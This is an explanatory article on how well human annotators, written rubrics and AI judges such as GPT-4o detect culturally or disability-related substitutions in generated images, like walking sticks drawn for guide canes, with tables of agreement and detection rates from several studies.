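Evaluators in several groups noticed features from neighbouring cultures. The Kazakh group found Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian and Russian elements in pictures of their country, and the South Korean group found Chinese and Japanese ones. People from further away might have accepted these pictures as generally Central Asian or East Asian.

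Even people with the right knowledge can overlook things when they label many pictures. Representatives of disability organizations who worked with Thieme and colleagues marked the objects that mattered to their communities, but they marked a footstool in some pictures and left it unmarked in others. An evaluator who relies on one expert should therefore show that person some of the pictures twice.

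### What participants said about Western defaults

*Back to the Communities* also included workshops with 34 people from countries such as Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon and Mexico. When they asked Gemini for a "standard breakfast", it almost always produced North American-style bacon and eggs. Most participants considered this a problem. Someone who eats bacon and eggs every morning would have less reason to notice the substitution.

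Participants were also concerned about prompts that did name a culture. They didn't want a model to draw chapati or Ethiopian injera instead of canjeero, a Somali flatbread, and suggested that a model should tell the user when it lacks enough information. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognizable picture of Rohingya culture.

The Mexican, Swiss and Irish evaluators said pictures of their countries looked Americanized. The Mexicans recognized the colourful decorations from the Pixar film *Coco*, which belong to the Day of the Dead rather than everyday life. For a birthday party in Ireland, Gemini drew shamrocks and leprechaun hats. These decorations clearly refer to Mexico and Ireland, so a foreign viewer might take them as evidence that the model had drawn the country well.

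### Outsiders and exaggerated pictures

Companies often hire annotators who have no connection with the objects they judge. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, studied how annotators' location affects their judgements. They collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, with 15 to 25 annotators in each region. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts, and included real photographs and images from two generators.

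In one task, a person from each region looked at the same picture, said whether it showed the named object, and chose the regions that have similar objects. People were more likely than outsiders to recognize real photographs from their own region as representative of it. The overall results for generated pictures were mixed, but in the examples of disagreement, outsiders often accepted stereotypes that people from the region rejected, such as very simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa. People from the region more often accepted ordinary things, such as a bag without a regional pattern.

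Outsiders may judge whether an object is real by how typical it looks, so they may accept a false object and reject a real one that looks too plain. For example, they could prefer a mridangam with false carvings to a genuine one with a plain body.

The result that comes closest to showing substitution is that African annotators said some generated pictures of a "cooking pot in Africa" contained no cooking pot, while annotators elsewhere said they did. The same happened with storefronts in Southeast Asia.

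Only one person from each region judged each picture, so some of these disagreements may be between individuals rather than regions. Hall and colleagues found that people could also disagree about cooking pots in real photographs from their own region. The regions are also very large. The study treats anyone in Africa as an insider for a picture of Africa, although a person in Nairobi may know less about a Senegalese cooking pot than a French-speaking Swiss person knows about Swiss German clothes.

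Hall and colleagues recommend asking both insiders and outsiders and comparing their answers, since the differences can reveal stereotypes. This is better than pooling the answers, because with one annotator from each of the three regions, two outsiders could always outvote the only insider. Outsiders' answers are still useful, because most people who see a picture of a guide cane don't use one. Their answers can show how likely a walking stick is to pass unnoticed in its place in a leaflet or a textbook.

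Some annotators looked things up on Google. This should help with a named object, because a search for "guide cane" can lead to photographs from organizations for blind people. It may mislead annotators who are judging what looks typical of Africa, because the results can repeat the stereotypes that the annotators are supposed to detect.

### Annotators with a written rubric

A written rubric should let people judge an object they don't know well. In Johnson and colleagues' test of newer generators, the second annotator had not worked with the participants, but agreed with the first on at least 88% of the pictures of every object except the guide cane.

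The agreement between the annotators is less impressive than it looks, because the first annotator failed nearly every picture except those of canes. The last column shows how often their labels would have matched if the second annotator had failed every picture.

| Object | Passed by first annotator | Actual agreement | Agreement if the second failed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
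| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Annotators would have agreed more about the pictures of notetakers if they had failed every one than they did by judging them carefully. They agreed least about the guide cane, partly because it was the only object with a reasonable number of good pictures, which gave them more chances to differ. As generators improve and more pictures pass, agreement on the other objects could fall too.

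The annotators discussed their disagreements afterwards and traced many of them to the wording. Some of it was easy to fix, for example by changing the cane's white "sections" to "at least one section".

Other criteria left out details that participants had discussed in the workshops. One was that the saree must not have "heavy" embellishment. Participants had agreed that the woven gold border could have a decorative pattern, and the criterion was meant to exclude extra decoration on the body of the saree. The second annotator had not heard those conversations and thought it ruled out all embellishment. A clearer version would be "no embellishment except in the woven border".

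The annotators also differed over whether a boat was long and narrow enough and whether a Pallanguzhi looked too much like another board game. The Pallanguzhi criterion tests for look-alikes, so disagreement over it affects how many substitutions the rubric finds. The rubric uses words such as "resemble" without specifying how close the resemblance has to be. The rubric's author could remember which workshop pictures participants had rejected and why, but the second annotator had only the text.

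Johnson and colleagues suggest clearer wording, discussion between annotators, and a guide with example pictures and advice on borderline cases. Example pictures seem most promising for look-alike criteria, because they can show where participants set the boundary. The second annotator was also a co-author, so hired annotators with less interest in the objects might agree with the rubric's author even less.

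### Judging a picture from its description

Blind people know best whether a guide cane would work, but many can't see the picture. In the UK workshops, blind participants relied on the facilitator's descriptions and could ask their partner for more detail. One partner was also visually impaired, so that pair probably depended more on the facilitator's descriptions.

A description can reveal a substitution without naming it. When the facilitator described one workshop picture as showing a deep brown wooden cane with a curved grip, a participant who knew guide canes could work out that it was a walking stick. If the facilitator had only said "a cane with a rubber tip", the participant might have accepted the picture.

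The description template seems to have left out length. Of the 15 cane descriptions that Johnson and colleagues print, only one uses the word "long", and it is for the cane with two parallel sticks. A straight-handled white cane that reached only to the user's hip would therefore have sounded correct. Participants knew that length mattered, since it is in the rubric, but they had to think to ask about it.

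How useful the descriptions of braille were depended on what the describer noticed. One included the two irregular rows of dots, which is enough for a braille reader to reject the device. In another, the markings on a device's buttons "resemble Braille", so a listener can't tell whether they are readable. Someone who doesn't know braille could easily write the second description for either device.

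*Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) found no established standard for evaluating descriptions of visual content. The rubric could provide one for objects. If a description includes enough detail to answer every criterion, a blind evaluator can apply the rubric without relying on the describer's opinion. For example, the describer should report how many rows of dots there are or how high the cane reaches on the user's body, and let the evaluator name the object.

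### Aids for people who check pictures

Most people who use a generated picture of disability won't have an expert or a rubric to consult. Mack and colleagues tested two aids with the 103 US adults who rated pictures for a presentation. The aids were the page about stereotypes and a short comment on each picture by the AI model GPT-4o mini. Participants received one, both or neither, then rated the same ten pictures again.

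The page made people significantly less willing to use stereotyped pictures, but the AI comments did not. Neither aid significantly changed how well people thought the pictures represented disabled people. Some participants saw the stereotype and still wanted the picture because they thought the person in it should "look disabled". One wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". Someone who checks only that a device is present is unlikely to notice if it is the wrong one.

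The aids worked better for errors that can be explained in a sentence. Both often included a warning that blind people do not wear blindfolds, and two participants lowered their rating of an image of a blindfolded person from 7 to 1. Participants found it harder to tell whether a real type of device was drawn correctly. One suspected that something was wrong with a hearing device but did not feel familiar enough with such devices to say.

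The AI comments could also mislead people. For 17 of the 50 pictures, the AI reported no stereotypes although the researchers had found at least one. Participants changed their ratings in line with these mistakes about 55% of the time. One person raised a rating because the AI had found nothing wrong, even while acknowledging that the AI could make mistakes. A false "no stereotypes detected" may therefore be worse than no comment, because it can lead someone to drop a justified doubt.

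People who read the page became less confident in their ability to judge the pictures. Mack and colleagues suggest that these readers had begun to see how complicated the subject is. Lower confidence could be useful if it leads people to ask someone who uses the device, but the study didn't test whether it does.

To help with guide canes, the page would have to be more specific, because a general warning about inaccurate devices doesn't show readers what an accurate one looks like. It could show a guide cane next to a walking stick and label the guide cane's straight handle and greater length.

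## Whether AI judges notice the substitute

An AI judge is a model that takes images and text as input, which evaluators use to score generated pictures. Unlike a similarity score, it can apply a written rubric. It can also score thousands of pictures that nobody has time to check. Whether it catches a walking stick drawn when the prompt asked for a "guide cane" depends on how well it applies each criterion.

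### What the judge receives

Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge the same 300 pictures of six objects that they had labelled by hand. With each picture, they sent a text that contained:

- a statement that the model was an expert at assessing generated images of the object
- the prompt, such as "A photo of a guide cane"
- the rubric's criteria, grouped by theme, with an explanation of each theme
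- an instruction to answer 1 or 0 for each criterion, and to give an overall 1 only if every criterion was met

The team instructed the judge, GPT-4o, to rely on the picture, the prompt, the criteria and its own understanding of the object. They didn't show it a photograph of a real guide cane or require it to explain its answers. GPT-4o can answer differently each time, so they ran it five times per picture and averaged the results. They were testing whether the approach was feasible and didn't try to find the best instructions.

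Some criteria prohibit an object. For example, the judge has to answer 1 when a picture does *not* show a wooden walking stick. A judge that misses the negation would give the opposite answer. The study doesn't measure how often this happened.

### High agreement, wrong passes

The judge's overall verdict matched the human one for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. This is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because few pictures deserved to pass and a judge that failed every picture would also have matched most of the human verdicts.

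The human annotator passed 4 of the 50 pictures for the braille notetaker. Over five runs, the judge passed an average of 65% of those four (2.6 pictures) and 17% of the 46 bad ones (about 7.8). Only about a quarter of the roughly ten pictures it passed in each run were therefore right. The judge agreed with the human on 82% of the pictures, but rejecting every picture would have produced 92% agreement.

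The same calculation for the other objects uses the published percentages, so the last column is approximate.

| Object | Passed by human | Passed by judge | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything | Judge's passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 76% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 25% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 33% |
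| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 36% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

The judge agreed with the human on 83% of the 300 pictures, while rejecting every picture would have matched the human on 85%. The judge agreed more often than that only for the guide cane. As with the human annotators, agreement above 80% is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell good pictures from bad ones.

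The AI judge was too lenient on five of the six objects. A company that relied on it would report that 17% of its snake boat images were acceptable when none were.

GPT-4o's result on guide canes is more encouraging than the rest. It agreed with the first human annotator on 84% of the canes, while the second annotator agreed on only 64%. On the other five objects, the second annotator agreed with the first more often than GPT-4o did, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

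The judge's passes on notetakers were unreliable in large part because few of the pictures were good. If half had been good and the judge had made errors at the same rates, about 79% of the pictures it passed would have been good. Better generators should therefore make a judge's passes more reliable, as long as their remaining mistakes are no harder to spot.

### How many look-alikes the judge caught

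For substitution, the look-alike criteria matter more than the overall verdict. The human annotator found the fault in some pictures, and the detection rate in the table below is the share of those pictures that the judge also marked. The last column gives the share of the other pictures that the judge wrongly marked as having the fault.

| What the picture resembles | Pictures with the fault | Detection rate | False alarms |
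|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld calculator, for a braille notetaker | 12 | 13% | 3% |
| Tablecloth, curtain or mundu, for a saree | 20 | 14% | 10% |
| Another board game, for a Pallanguzhi | 7 | 26% | 1% |
| Another passenger boat, for a snake boat | 31 | 48% | 20% |
| Pen and paper, for a braille notetaker | 1 | 80% | 9% |
| Another drum, for a mridangam | 35 | 82% | 3% |
| Candy cane, for a guide cane | 10 | 84% | 15% |
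| Laptop, for a braille notetaker | 4 | 85% | 28% |
| Wooden walking stick, for a guide cane | 0 | untested | 4% |
| Manual typewriter, for a braille notetaker | 0 | untested | 0% |

In total, the judge caught about 62 of 120 violations, or roughly half. Drums account for a large part of the violations it caught. Without them, it caught about 34 of 85, or 40%. No single object is close to typical, so an evaluator who tested the judge only on drums would greatly overestimate its performance on sarees.

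Detection rates also have to be compared with false alarm rates. The 85% detection rate for laptops is based on only four laptops, and the judge also reported a laptop in about 13 of the other 46 pictures, so only about one in five of its laptop warnings was right. For sarees, it flagged 14% of the bad pictures and 10% of the good ones, so its warnings are almost no help in telling whether the cloth is a saree.

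No picture in the set showed a wooden walking stick, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o would flag the substitution that DALL-E 2 made in 2022. The nearest evidence is that GPT-4o caught 72% of the 21 canes with curved handles and wrongly flagged only 3% of the straight ones. A plain wooden walking stick should be easier to catch than the canes with curved handles, because it fails several criteria and GPT-4o has to catch only one of those failures.

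### Correcting a judge's count

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its totals. If p is the true share of pictures with a fault, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the judge will flag a share

q = ps + (1 − p)f

which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For snake boats, s is 0.48 and f is 0.20. Suppose the judge flags 25% of a new generator's boats. The best estimate of the true share is then (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.48 − 0.20), or about 18%.

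The correction is unreliable when s and f are close. For sarees the denominator is only 0.04, so a change of one percentage point in the share of pictures the judge flags would move the estimate by 25 points. More pictures from the new generator wouldn't fix that, because the error rates were estimated from only 50 sarees. The formula also assumes that the new generator makes mistakes of the same kind as the old ones, which is doubtful if it draws better.

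### What the judge sees and what it misses

Johnson and colleagues report agreement above 80% for 44% of the 48 criteria in the six rubrics, and below 50% for 10% of them. They conclude that GPT-4o handled visually obvious features such as colour well but did badly on specific shapes, arrangements of parts and materials.

The judge was 98% accurate on whether a cane had white sections, but every cane had some, so the figure shows only that it seldom overlooked white that was there. The sarees are a better test of whether it notices errors, since seven of them had the wrong colour or border. The judge's agreement on that criterion was 84%, but it caught about 3% of those errors.

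Detection rates give a clearer picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

| Fault | Pictures with the fault | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saree doesn't show its pleats and drape | 38 | 90% | 13% |
| Drum isn't lying on its side | 32 | 88% | 11% |
| Drum has the wrong overall shape | 38 | 85% | 0% |
| Cane has a curved handle | 21 | 72% | 3% |
| Cane isn't a long stick | 16 | 44% | 15% |
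| Drum lacks proper black discs | 40 | 41% | 0% |
| Braille isn't in valid cells | 45 | 35% | 24% |
| Drum has detailed patterns on its body | 33 | 18% | 6% |
| Drum lacks lengthwise straps | 34 | 14% | 7% |
| Cane is deformed | 9 | 11% | 0% |
| Game pieces are too small | 20 | 1% | 0% |

The judge did best on features that fill much of the picture, such as the outline of the drum or the way it lies. It did worst on small parts, counting and damage. Decoration doesn't fit this pattern. Carving on a drum is easy to see, but the judge missed most of it. On the snake boats it made the opposite error, flagging 69% of the plain bows as decorated. It may have seen the surfaces well enough but drawn the line between plain and decorated differently from the annotator.

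These misses matter more as generators improve. A bad picture from a weak generator usually breaks many criteria, and the judge can reject it by noticing any one of them. A judge that catches each fault 40% of the time, independently of the others, would reject 92% of pictures with five faults but only 40% of pictures with one. GPT Image-1 mostly made single mistakes, such as invalid braille or a patterned drum, and GPT-4o usually misses both.

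### Knowing an object and recognizing it

Two failures that need different remedies can make an AI judge miss a substitute. The judge may lack information about what the named object looks like, or it may be able to describe the object but not recognize it in a picture.

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether 11 models could briefly describe a cultural concept given its name and whether they could name it when shown a picture. The test used 3,216 pictures of 1,090 concepts, including foods and musical instruments, from 14 regions of the world. The table shows results for four of the models.

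| Model | Described from its name | Recognized in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 77.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 82.8 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine in ten of the concepts, but its score for naming them by sight was less than half as high. Making a model larger mostly improved its descriptions. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on descriptions, but less than 2 points higher on recognition. A model's ability to describe a concept was only weakly related to its ability to recognize it.

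Part of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. A short definition can be correct yet omit most of what a person would need to recognize the object, whereas a picture has one correct name. Naming an unknown object is also harder than judging a picture, because the judge already has the name and only has to check whether the picture fits it.

Even so, the result helps explain GPT-4o's errors with the mridangam. When GPT-4o wrote its own rubric for the drum, it left out the black disc on each head. The community's rubric included the disc, which should have filled any gap in the model's knowledge, but GPT-4o still accepted the discs on 59% of the 40 drums that had no proper ones. The remaining problem must lie in how it read the pictures, or in whether it read them at all. Given the name "mridangam" and the information that mridangams have discs, a model could answer yes without checking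 the picture.

To test whether an AI judge relies on an object's name instead of the image, an evaluator could show it a plain snare drum and ask whether the heads have black discs, once with the drum labelled "mridangam" and once with no label. If the judge reports discs more often with the label, the name is influencing its answers.

The calculators may be a different case. The community's rubric for a braille notetaker excludes devices shaped like calculators with an electronic screen, but the judge missed nearly all of them. GPT-4o's own rubric wrongly required a screen, so the judge may have treated it as a normal part of the device despite the community's rubric.

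One way to repair a judge is to edit its parameters to correct the name it gives a picture. Nikandrou and colleagues tried several such methods. They worked for single recognition errors, but the edited models had trouble connecting the corrected name to other information about the object. For example, a model that had learned to recognize the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, often couldn't answer from the picture where people play it. Performance also fell quickly with successive edits, so this isn't yet a practical way to teach a judge hundreds of objects.

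### Guidelines, questions and worked examples

Other researchers have tried giving judges more help than a list of criteria. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, used prompts that disability organizations had written about everyday life, such as a visually impaired person tending crops. Three generators, GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, made 1,200 pictures of blind or low-vision people. Five researchers who work closely with these communities checked them against guidelines that list six faults:

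- distorted bodies
- unrealistic eyes
- blindfolds and other out-of-place eye coverings
- walking sticks used to navigate, including wooden ones and ones with candy-cane stripes
- guide canes held or placed wrongly
- braille devices or books without tactile dots, or that nobody could read with their hands

They found at least one fault in 32.2% of the pictures, although two existing safety detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, had passed every one. Developers built these detectors to find things like violence and sexual content, so a generator's ordinary safety filter does not protect against a wrong cane.

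Xu and colleagues then gave the guidelines to 15 models and measured how well they found the bad pictures. Their measure, F1, combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the judge's alarms that are right. Recall, R, is the share of bad pictures that it flags, which is the same as a detection rate. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that finds no bad pictures. A judge that flags every picture has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of bad pictures, here about 0.32, so its F1 is 0.49. A score near 0.49 could therefore come from a judge that can't tell bad pictures from good ones.

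| Judge | Help given | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | – | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | Guidelines only | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | Guidelines only | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | Five worked examples | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Separate yes/no questions | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | Separate yes/no questions | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | Separate yes/no questions | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
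| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Separate yes/no questions | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA (7B) | Training on 90 pictures | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Four of these judges have F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.50, but they are not equally good. GPT-4o mini flagged nearly everything, and its flags were correct no more often than chance. GPT-4o with worked examples found almost half of the bad pictures, and more than half of its flags were correct. The small Qwen model did nearly as well with questions written by people, while the GPT models wrote their own. Worked examples and well-made questions can therefore both help, but the paper's headline F1 scores don't show which judges they helped.

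GPT-5's score of zero is poor evidence that newer models are worse judges than GPT-4o. If a judge flagged pictures at random, about 32% of its flags would be correct, but GPT-5's precision was only 1% with the guidelines alone and 7% with worked examples. Not knowing about disability can't explain a result so far below chance. The way the test posed the task or processed GPT-5's answers may have contributed.

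Disagreement in the human labels also limits how well any judge can score. On a sample of 100 pictures of blind people, the experts, who know blind users well, had an F1 of 0.77 against one another. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for guide canes held wrongly and 0.69 for faulty braille devices. It was 0.00 for walking sticks counted as the wrong object, which were rare in the sample, and no two experts flagged the same picture for one.

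The F1 scores in the table cover all six faults together, so a judge could score well by detecting blindfolds and still miss every stick. GPT-4o produced correct explanations of some cane errors when prompted about them directly. In one picture, a white cane lay horizontally across a row of plants, and GPT-4o's explanation was that a cane should extend in front of the person to sense changes in the ground. That was a selected example, and the prompt had already named the fault.

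When Xu and colleagues trained a model and then removed one fault from the guidelines, its scores on the other faults changed by 16% to 23% on average. A community that revises its rubric, for example to allow red tape on canes, may need to have the judge retrained and retested.

### Training a judge on a community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) trains a judge on overall ratings instead of the list of faults. The researchers worked with the three organizations that had built picture libraries with Thieme and colleagues, and asked the leader of each library project to rate about 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5. The researchers used 70% of each set to train a copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model, and the rest to choose the best version.

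They tested each "community scorer" on 90 to 120 new pictures that the same leader rated. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which compares the order in which two raters put each pair of pictures:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

This is the simplest version, for ratings without ties. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Scorer | Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | People with dwarfism, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
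|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore, a general AI judge | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The training clearly helped, since the untrained Phi-4 was no better than chance. But the result for blind and low-vision people is still weak. A τ of 0.22 means the scorer ordered about 61% of pairs the same way the leader did, compared with 50% for guessing. Its lead over LLaVAScore was too small to be statistically reliable for any of the three communities.

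The scorers were more useful as filters than those correlations suggest. When the researchers kept only pictures scoring at least 4, the scorers passed 69% to 90% of the well-rated pictures and 20% to 50% of the badly rated ones. The untrained model passed 95% to 100% of the badly rated pictures.

A community scorer is a poor tool for finding substitutes, however, because the ratings don't isolate the object. The Kenyan leader for people with vision impairments would give a high rating to a respectful classroom scene with a learner's hands on a braille device, even if the generator drew the device imperfectly. One test prompt includes "a blind person with a walking stick and a guide dog", so a picture with a walking stick would match it.

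The leader's ratings also shifted over time. When the leader rated some pictures again six months later, the two rounds agreed only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Several ratings fell because the leader now noticed faults such as an implausible assistive device or a cane used incorrectly. An AI judge trained on the first round would have learned to overlook those faults.

### Letting the judge choose the picture

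A judge can also choose which of a generator's pictures the user sees. This could help with substitution when the generator gets the object right some of the time, but only if the judge can tell which pictures are right. DALL-E 3 drew an acceptable guide cane in four attempts out of ten, so if its attempts are independent, a set of four would contain at least one acceptable cane 87% of the time.

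In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested this with pictures from CULTURALFRAMES, the collection of scenes from ten countries that people there had rated. For each of 300 prompts, an AI judge picked one of three or four candidate pictures. Seo scored each choice by how well people had rated that picture for matching the prompt, from 0 to 1. Choosing at random would average 0.73, and always choosing the highest-rated picture would average 0.93.

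Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, averaged 0.77, below the 0.80 for plain CLIP similarity, mostly because the order of the pictures affected its choices. It picked the first picture 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of prompts when Seo reordered the pictures. For a prompt about a Chilean family eating pastel de choclo, a corn pie, it chose whichever picture came first, so the user would have received one rated 0, 0.5 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

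The 8-billion-parameter version of the same model showed almost no bias toward the first picture and averaged about 0.83, better than CLIP. It still changed its choice on 43% of prompts when the order of the pictures changed.

Showing the pictures in several orders and taking a vote raised the smaller model's average to about 0.80. Agreement from a second judge can be misleading if both judges share a weakness, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Seo paired the 4-billion-parameter model with a weaker one that also preferred early pictures, and on the prompts where the two agreed, their choice was worse than random.

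These ratings measure how well a whole scene matched the prompt, not how often the judge picked the right object. Judging four pictures that differ only in the handle of a cane would probably be harder than judging pictures of four different family meals.

### Testing a newer judge

GPT-4o is now an old model, and none of these studies tests a current model with a rubric for look-alike objects. The evidence is mixed on whether newer models would judge better. Seo's larger judge did not have a serious fault found in the smaller one, which suggests that some errors disappear as models improve. But Nikandrou and colleagues found that visual recognition improved much more slowly than knowledge expressed in text, and GPT-5.2 still recognized fewer than half of the concepts.

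Anyone who plans to rely on a newer judge can easily test it on photographs of real guide canes and real walking sticks, which don't require a generator. These photographs would fill the gap that Johnson and colleagues had to leave, and the instructions and rubrics from their study are public. The set should contain both objects in similar numbers, so that a judge that rejects every image scores only about 50%. It should also include generated hybrids, such as white canes with curved handles, since a judge that passes the easy cases may fail on these.

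About 100 pictures with a given fault are enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. If a judge catches all 50 walking sticks, its true miss rate is probably below 6%. Most of the detection rates for GPT-4o come from far fewer pictures than that, so a new test of GPT-4o or its successors could easily produce different rates.
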